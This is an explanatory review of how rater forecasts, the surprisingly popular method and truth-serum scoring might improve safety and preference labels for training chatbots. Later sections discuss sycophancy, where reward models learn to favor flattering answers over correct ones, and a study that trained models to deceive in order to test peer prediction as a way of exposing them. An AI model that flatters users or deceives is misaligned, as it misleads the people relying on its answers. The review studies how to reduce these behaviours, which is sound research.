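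Raters sometimes disagree because they draw the line between hateful and offensive in different places. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that 42.6% of rater disagreement in HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, was about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. Models trained on the data were about 80% accurate on posts where raters agreed and 58% where they disagreed. None of the three attempts to fix this after labeling worked, and Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the labeling itself has to change. Asking raters to predict each other's judgments would be one such change, but it would mostly reveal where raters think other people draw the line. A developer who wants one consistent standard would do better to write a clearer definition of hate.

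### Have researchers tested this on safety labels?

No published study appears to have tested the surprisingly popular method or the truth serum on human labels for toxicity, misinformation, content moderation or chatbot safety. Researchers have compared people's forecasts of what others find toxic or offensive with those people's own judgments, but these comparisons don't show whether the forecasts can correct a vote. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses Prelec's scoring formula to train a language model not to tell users what they want to hear, which is a different problem from paying human raters.

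The closest evidence comes from content moderation. In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) had 34 online workers apply a rule against rudeness to comments from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. For 200 of the comments, workers also predicted whether at least five of six other raters would agree with one another. Workers earned 10 cents for each correct prediction.

Workers' predictions were right 62% of the time and identified 40% of the contested comments. The reported figures imply that about 39% of comments were contested, so a worker who always predicted agreement would have been right only slightly less often, about 61% of the time. The predictions were still somewhat informative, since comments were contested in 52% of cases when a worker expected disagreement and about 34% when the worker expected agreement. But workers didn't predict which answer would win or by how much, so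 these data can't be used to test the surprisingly popular method.

DICES would suit such a test because it has labels from both a large crowd and experts. Wang and colleagues compared the two sets of labels after excluding 19 raters with suspicious answers, which left 104.

| | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority: safe | 46% | 30% |
| Crowd majority: unsafe | 4% | 20% |

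The majority vote was "safe" on three fifths of the conversations that experts called unsafe, so a method that detects informed minorities would have many labels to correct. Researchers could ask a similar crowd to forecast the votes on these conversations, then check whether the surprisingly popular answers match the experts' labels better than the majority answers do.

Researchers would also have to decide how far to trust the experts. In one conversation, a user celebrating the Fourth of July talked about setting off fireworks, and the chatbot wished them a blast. Experts marked the reply unsafe because fireworks are regulated goods. Raters who disagreed may have been unaware of the company's policy rather than of any danger. Wang and colleagues therefore describe such disagreements as differences in expertise, since experts know the policy and raters know their own communities.

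### Simpler ways to find a minority concern

A developer can bring many minority concerns to light without forecasts. The easiest way is to lower the share of raters who must object before an item is reviewed to less than half. With a cutoff of 25%, the bleach recipe would be reviewed even though the surprisingly popular method doesn't flag it. The advice about chewing gum would be reviewed too, but a doctor or chemist could quickly tell which warning is valid. The cutoff is no better than forecasts at distinguishing knowledge from error, but it doesn't require objectors to guess correctly how many people agree with them.

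A lower cutoff can't help if nobody on the panel shares the concern. If 8% of the rater pool has a particular disability, a random panel of five will include none of them about 66% of the time. The developer would need 28 randomly chosen raters for a 90% chance of including at least one. Recruiting affected people directly makes more sense. If three quarters of people with the disability find a joke degrading, a majority of a panel of five such raters will say so about 90% of the time.

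Such raters can also notice things that outsiders miss. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity*, argue that people who identify with the subject of a comment can give more nuanced ratings than randomly chosen raters. Wang and colleagues cite a study of Twitter images in which community members recognized gang-related items that specially trained social work students missed. But it matters who volunteers. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) cites earlier findings that feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagree with crowd workers about hate speech, and activists may also disagree with other members of the groups they defend.

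Developers who already have a diverse pool can report each group's answers separately. Rastogi and colleagues simulated this by repeatedly drawing five ratings per image from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 bias images, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 that the rest of the pool would probably have passed. These figures may be partly due to chance, because each image had only about six ratings from any one ethnic group and repeated draws of five mostly reused the same people's ratings.

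Groups may also use a rating scale differently. If one group's 3 means the same as another's 2, comparing averages would exaggerate or hide a disagreement. Mishra and colleagues therefore check whether a group gives higher scores to items that are more likely to be violations, and whether its scores separate violations from harmless items. The results depend on how violations are defined. If the crowd's collective judgment is the standard, a minority that sees real harm in other items will seem not to respond to severity.

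Language models might eventually spare developers some of this recruiting. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) compared GPT-4's safety ratings of the DICES conversations with ratings from 112 people. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the crowd's average, higher than the typical individual rater's 0.51 but lower than the 0.72 for an average of three people. The researchers also asked GPT-4 to predict which of two racial groups had found a conversation more unsafe, comparing White raters with Black, Asian and Latinx raters. Its predictions had almost no correlation with the actual differences.

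GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this result is weak evidence about current models. The test was also harder than it looks, because small groups of raters can differ by chance. With about 22 raters per group, two groups with identical views would differ by 10 points or more on nearly half of the conversations if a third of people object. Even a perfect model of each group's views couldn't have predicted those differences. In the later Google image study, a small model also did poorly at rating images as particular groups would.

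Models can do better when they learn from a group's actual answers. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) reports a model that improved on a baseline by 22% at predicting how members of the group a text targets would rate it. A developer could use such predictions to find items where the group probably disagrees with the majority and send them to human moderators. The model worked about as well with only raters' race, social media use and opinions about toxic content as with their full demographic details, so developers may be able to collect less personal information.

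Whether such a model helps minorities depends on how a developer uses it. In simulations on a large toxicity dataset, Koshy and colleagues sent a comment to a panel when the first reviewer's decision differed from the model's prediction of the majority view. Sending just over 30% of comments to panels made decisions about as consistent as sending all of them. But consistency meant matching the majority of five raters, so a valid minority objection would count as an error to correct. Choosing comments by predicted disagreement instead exposed more dissent than random selection, but did little for consistency. A developer looking for minority concerns should therefore choose items by predicted disagreement and not settle them by a majority vote of the panel.

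## Do forecasts improve preference data and the models trained on it?

Experts can often check whether a reply is safe, but many preference questions have no correct answer. For example, a rater who prefers a short reply to a long one is neither right nor wrong. Forecasts would still change what a model learns from such raters, but how much and in what direction depends on how the developer uses the forecasts.

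### One pair of replies, four training labels

Suppose 100 raters compare reply A with reply B. Sixty prefer A, but on average, the raters predict that 75% will. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting gap between the two replies' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A.

| Training label | Share for A | Score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' own choices | 60% | 0.41 |
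| Forecasts | 75% | 1.10 |
| Average of the two | 67.5% | 0.73 |
| Surprisingly popular answer | 0% | negative, with no limit |

In the last row every label favors B, so only other training data and the limits of the training process keep the gap finite.

The next training step magnifies these differences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the developer trains the chatbot to earn high scores without drifting too far from a reference model. The ideal result multiplies the reference model's odds of giving A instead of B by

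exp((r(A) − r(B))/β),

where a smaller β allows more drift. With β at 0.2 and even odds to begin with, a chatbot trained on own choices would give reply B about 12% of the time. One trained on forecasts would give it 0.4% of the time, although 40% of raters prefer it.

Forecasts can also err in the other direction. In the study of political statements, they were too close to the middle of the scale. Here, that error would shrink the gap and make the chatbot's replies more varied.

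For a single pair with three raters, the forecasts would still be the better estimate of what people like. If raters who prefer A forecast 79% and the others forecast 69%, the typical error is about 28 points for the votes and 15 for the forecasts. But according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a reward model can score any possible output, so it has to learn patterns that hold across many pairs. If 1,000 similar pairs each have three votes, the error of the average vote falls below one point, while the forecasts are still 15 points off. The break-even points calculated earlier for single items therefore overstate how useful forecasts would be for training a reward model.

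Individual choices are noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 cases. People who pick their usual favorite 80% of the time would repeat their choice that often, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Much of this noise should average out over a large dataset, but an error that most forecasters share will not.

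### When no hidden fact favors the less popular reply

Reply A got 60% of the votes, less than the forecast of 75%, so the surprisingly popular method picks B. If the replies answer a math problem, B may well be the correct choice. Reply A may contain an error that most raters miss, and the 40% who notice it may realize they are in the minority.

Now suppose the replies are two poems. Sixty of 100 people prefer the first, and everyone overestimated how many would. The method again picks the second poem, but here no hidden fact makes it better. Training on this label would teach the chatbot to write the kind of poem that most readers like less. With the forecasts above, the first poem would need at least 77 of 100 votes for the method to pick it.

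The method's proof doesn't apply here because the developer wants to know the votes themselves. The forecasts show only that people misjudged each other's taste, which doesn't make the second poem better.

Small panels don't help. If each rater has a 60% chance of preferring the first poem, the method picks the second about two thirds of the time with five raters and 78% of the time with three.

Real preference labels often mix fact and taste. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues asked raters of code to consider the general criteria and also whether the code followed established style and had enough comments to be readable. A program can be correct but hard to read. A developer using forecasts could ask raters separately which program works and which one they like better, then apply the surprisingly popular method only to the first question.

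When tastes differ, the developer may not need to pick a single winner. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) treats each user's preferences as a separate learning task. Training a whole reward model on one person's few choices overfits, while a shared model misses individual differences, so the method learns a common starting point and adapts it to each user. For the 40 people who prefer the second poem, a model adapted to their own choices is more useful than a better estimate of what everyone else likes.

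### Ranking several items without forecasting every order

Developers sometimes ask raters to rank several replies instead of comparing two. The original "surprisingly popular" method would then require a forecast for every possible order. Four replies have 24 orders, and ten have about 3.6 million.

In 2021, Hosseini and colleagues avoided this by asking raters to predict only the most common order, or only the most common top choice, and breaking each answer into pairs. Suppose a rater ranks three replies A, C, B and predicts that the most common order will be B, A, C. The rater has voted for A over B, A over C and C over B, and has forecast that most people will put B over A, B over C and A over C. The method converts each forecast into a percentage, using two fixed numbers that the researchers tuned on questions with known answers. It then applies the surprisingly popular formula to each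 pair and combines the results.

The researchers tested this with 720 online workers, who ordered countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price. Each question had four items, so random guessing would get the top item wrong 75% of the time. The votes and the forecasts each did about that badly, but combining them reduced the error significantly. When participants gave full rankings for both their votes and their forecasts, the method beat every standard voting rule the researchers tried, even though those rules used three times as many votes. The reported averages cover all 60 questions, apparently including those used for tuning, so they may be slightly too favorable.

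If raters have time to give only one full ranking, it should probably be the forecast. Asking for a top choice and a forecast of the full order worked significantly better than asking for a full ranking and a forecast of the top choice. The two formats took similar amounts of time, and participants found them about equally difficult.

In *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models*, Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024) studied when the method recovers the true ranking and how many votes it needs. One of their models divides voters into groups with different levels of expertise. A voter's chance of giving a ranking is multiplied by φ for each pair in the wrong order. A ranking with one wrong pair is therefore 10% as likely as the true one for an expert with φ = 0.1, and 80% as likely for a poor judge with φ = 0.8.

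With four items and these two groups, their condition guarantees success in a large enough crowd if about 5% of voters are experts. With two items, as in most preference labeling, it requires almost 50%. Longer rankings make experts easier to detect because people who don't know the answer rarely agree on a long order by chance. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so fewer experts might be enough.

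However, the theory does not cover a majority that shares one misconception, like the raters who miss the wrong dose, which is where the surprisingly popular method is most useful. In its model, people make scattered mistakes, and even the poor judges are more likely to give the true ranking than any other. Choosing the most common ranking would therefore also succeed in a large enough crowd.

The number of votes required is another obstacle. The researchers' upper bound on this number grows roughly with the number of possible orders, though they note that working pair by pair could reduce it to the square of the number of items, under additional assumptions. In simulations where only 1% of voters were experts, the surprisingly popular method approached the true ranking with fewer votes than Copeland's rule, which ranks items by how many others they beat head to head.

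### SP-Rank

Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026) released *SP-Rank*, a public dataset for testing such methods, with 12,384 answers from 1,152 online workers in nine question formats. They describe each answer as a vote paired with a forecast, but two of the formats collected no forecast. If participants were evenly divided among formats, about 8,800 answers contain both. The data also seem to come largely from the team's earlier experiments, so *SP-Rank* isn't an independent replication. The 720 participants who ranked four items match those of the 2021 study, and the 432 who ranked five match those analyzed in 2024.

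The main test was to reconstruct a ranking of 50 items from answers about four at a time, or of 36 items from answers about five at a time. The table shows the correlation with the true ranking (Kendall's tau), averaged over countries, films and paintings. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 0.54 means 77% of pairs are in the right order. Maximin, the second voting rule in the table, ranks each item by its worst head-to-head result.

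| Vote and forecast | Copeland: votes only | Copeland: with forecasts | Maximin: votes only | Maximin: with forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Four items** | | | | |
| Full ranking, full ranking | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Full ranking, top choice | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Top choice, full ranking | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Top choice, top choice | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| **Five items** | | | | |
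| Top three, full ranking | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| Full ranking, full ranking | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Top two, top two | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Top choice, full ranking | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Full ranking, top choice | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Top choice, top three | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Top choice, top choice | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The largest gains depend partly on the voting rule used for comparison. With votes alone, Copeland's rule did little better than chance, while Maximin scored about 0.40, which left less room for improvement. Under Maximin, forecasts made the results slightly worse when participants gave only their top choice and predicted only the most popular top choice. That format is the closest to asking raters which of two replies they prefer and which one most others will prefer. Asking what percentage of others will prefer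 each reply would probably be more informative.

Forecasts improved some results for paintings by a surprisingly large amount. About 16 online workers per question fully ranked five paintings and forecast the most common ranking. Votes alone had a correlation of 0.09 with the true order of auction prices, and adding the forecasts raised it to 0.91. It would be worth repeating this with new paintings and new participants before relying on it.

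Hosseini and colleagues suggest using their data to train reward models but didn't test this. They acknowledge assuming that each question has a single true answer, as questions about a country's population or a painting's auction price do. Success on these questions gives some reason to try the method for judging whether a reply is accurate, but hardly any reason to use it for judging whether a reply is charming, which is a matter of taste.

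### What do preference datasets ask?

A developer who wanted to run this test on chatbot replies would need both raters' own preferences and their forecasts for the same pairs. Existing datasets tend not to include both. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India ranked chatbot replies, with instructions to rely solely on their own opinions. For *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six raters judged which reply to a coding request better served a person described to them, with instructions that correctness was not the criterion. These perspective-taking labels don't show what the raters themselves, or real users like the person described, would prefer.

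*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) pairs contested prompts with explicit scoring criteria drawn from the crowd's values, so a developer can inspect why people preferred a reply. Scores based on these criteria predicted held-out human rankings. The criteria are a serious alternative to forecasts for predicting what new people will like, and developers can also discuss and revise them.

Published trials that train a reward model on human forecasts are hard to find. A useful trial would include both factual and taste-based pairs and train separate models on raters' own choices, their forecasts, and surprisingly popular answers, with the same total rating time for each. Researchers could then check how often each model favors the correct reply on factual pairs and how well it predicts new raters' choices on taste-based pairs. A single overall accuracy score could hide a gain on factual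 pairs and a loss on taste-based ones.

### Would forecasts reward flattery?

Forecasts could worsen sycophancy, a known problem with preference training in which models tell users what they want to hear. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* cites earlier research showing that human raters often prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. Reward models can therefore learn to favor agreement over truth.

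Suppose a user says that antibiotics cure colds. Reply A warmly agrees, and reply B explains that antibiotics don't work against the viruses that cause colds. As in the first example, 60 of 100 raters prefer A and the average forecast for A is 75%. Training on forecasts would nearly triple the flattering reply's lead in the reward model, from 0.41 to 1.10. Raters who know the facts would add to the problem by correctly predicting that most people will prefer A. If the forecast were the only question, they couldn't report what they know.

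In this case the surprisingly popular method would help by picking B, which is correct. But the votes and forecasts are identical to those for the poems, and the method would pick B for the same reason it picked the less popular poem. The developer therefore has to know which pairs involve a fact.

Forecasts can favor the popular reply less than votes do. If the 40 raters who know about antibiotics assume that most people do too, they might forecast that only 30% of raters will choose A, the flattering reply. If the other 60 forecast 70%, the average is 54%, and training on forecasts would reward flattery less than training on votes would. The surprisingly popular method would then pick the flattering reply, because its 60% of the votes exceeds the 54% forecast.

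### A truth serum for language models

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* tests a method that uses no human raters. The researchers had ChatGPT draft 1,000 true-or-false questions, each with a statement of the user's position, and then checked them. During training, a small language model, SmolLM3-3B, answered each question 64 times, each time also predicting what percentage of people would answer "true". The researchers scored the 64 responses with the Bayesian truth serum, as if they came from 64 people. Without showing the model the correct answers, they trained it to produce more responses like the high-scoring ones.

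They then asked 100 new questions with and without the user's opinion and counted how often the answer changed. Training reduced this from 23% to 4%. Accuracy rose from 80% to 93% when the user stated an opinion and fell by two points when the user didn't. The table compares four alternatives, which all train on correct answers.

| Training method | Answers changed by the user's opinion | Change in accuracy under pressure | Computing operations (10^17) |
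|---|---|---|---|
| Truth serum | 4% | +13 points | 9.4 |
| Examples with made-up user opinions | 1% | +22 points | 0.1 |
| Adjusting only the parts of the model linked to sycophancy | 3% | +19 points | 0.1 |
| Learning from reasoning paths found by search | 17% | 0 points | over 1.1 |
| Reward for correct answers | 5% | +17 points | 6.9 |

The truth serum did nearly as well as the best alternatives without using any correct answers, but it took about 80 times as much computing as the two methods that used the least. The extra computing could be worthwhile when nobody knows the answers.

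It is less clear whether the truth serum worked for the reason its theory gives. When the researchers rewarded only surprisingly common answers and ignored the quality of the predictions, the model ended up giving the same answer to everything. This fits the theory, which needs accurate predictions to determine which answers are surprisingly common. But rewarding only the predictions reduced sycophancy almost as much as the full method did, even though that reward doesn't depend on the model's answer, and the researchers don't know why.

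Another payment rule, the Peer Truth Serum, requires no predictions. It pays raters for matching another response, and pays more when the shared answer has been rare. It reduced changed answers by 15 points, compared with 19 for the Bayesian truth serum. Two versions of Witkowski and Parkes's rule for small groups did not reduce them significantly. The researchers suspect that extra pay for rare answers explains the difference, but the small-group rule also uses only two other responses for each score, which makes its rewards much noisier.

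The main result was inconsistent across four other small models. With an ordinary prompt, the share of changed answers rose by one to three percentage points in three of them and fell by nine in the fourth. The researchers had picked the saved version of that fourth model by hand after looking at the correct answers. Results were better in conversations with repeated pressure, where all five models held their position longer on average, and the increase was significant in three. The researchers ran each experiment only once.

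This is weak evidence about paying human raters, because all 64 responses come from the same model with the same prompt. A common prior is far more plausible for them than for 64 people. The method also doesn't protect against errors the model has learned as fact. If it has learned that antibiotics cure colds, the reward encourages it to keep repeating that claim, even to a user who disagrees.

### Using a weak model to find honest answers

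Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used a different form of peer prediction. Several models answer a question, and a separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after seeing another's. The answer it has just seen earns

log(probability after seeing it / probability before).

If the expert's estimate rises from 2% to 6%, the answer scores ln 3, or about 1.1 points. An honest, informative answer should usually help the expert predict the other answers. The participating models make no forecasts, and the expert can be much weaker than they are.

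To test this as a training method, the researchers first made an eight-billion-parameter model less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then collected answers from four copies of a model, one of them instructed to deceive, and trained the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than having a seven-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly.

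The method was best at exposing deception when the expert was much weaker than the models it assessed. Direct judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror who can't work out the truth alone and depends on an informant. Such a juror gains a lot from an honest informant and is badly harmed by a dishonest one, which makes the two easier to tell apart.

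A method that detects deception may still fail to recognize correct answers. In a separate test, peer prediction scores from a seven-billion-parameter expert correlated with correctness at −0.16, while direct judgments by a model of that size correlated at 0.24. With half a billion parameters, peer prediction did better, at 0.19 compared with −0.02 for direct judgments. A developer with a strong, trustworthy judge would probably get better results by having it judge answers directly.

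The method can also fail when dishonest answers are common. With one seven-billion-parameter expert and four participants, deceptive answers earned more than honest ones when at least two participants were deceptive. A much smaller expert did better, but its results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. Human raters who all favor the same flattering reply could cause a similar problem without intending to deceive.

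Qiu and colleagues scored written answers of 300 to 1,000 words, including the reasoning. A rater's click on "A" contains much less information for an expert model to use, so a developer who wanted to try this with people would probably need written explanations. The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across mathematics topics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge.
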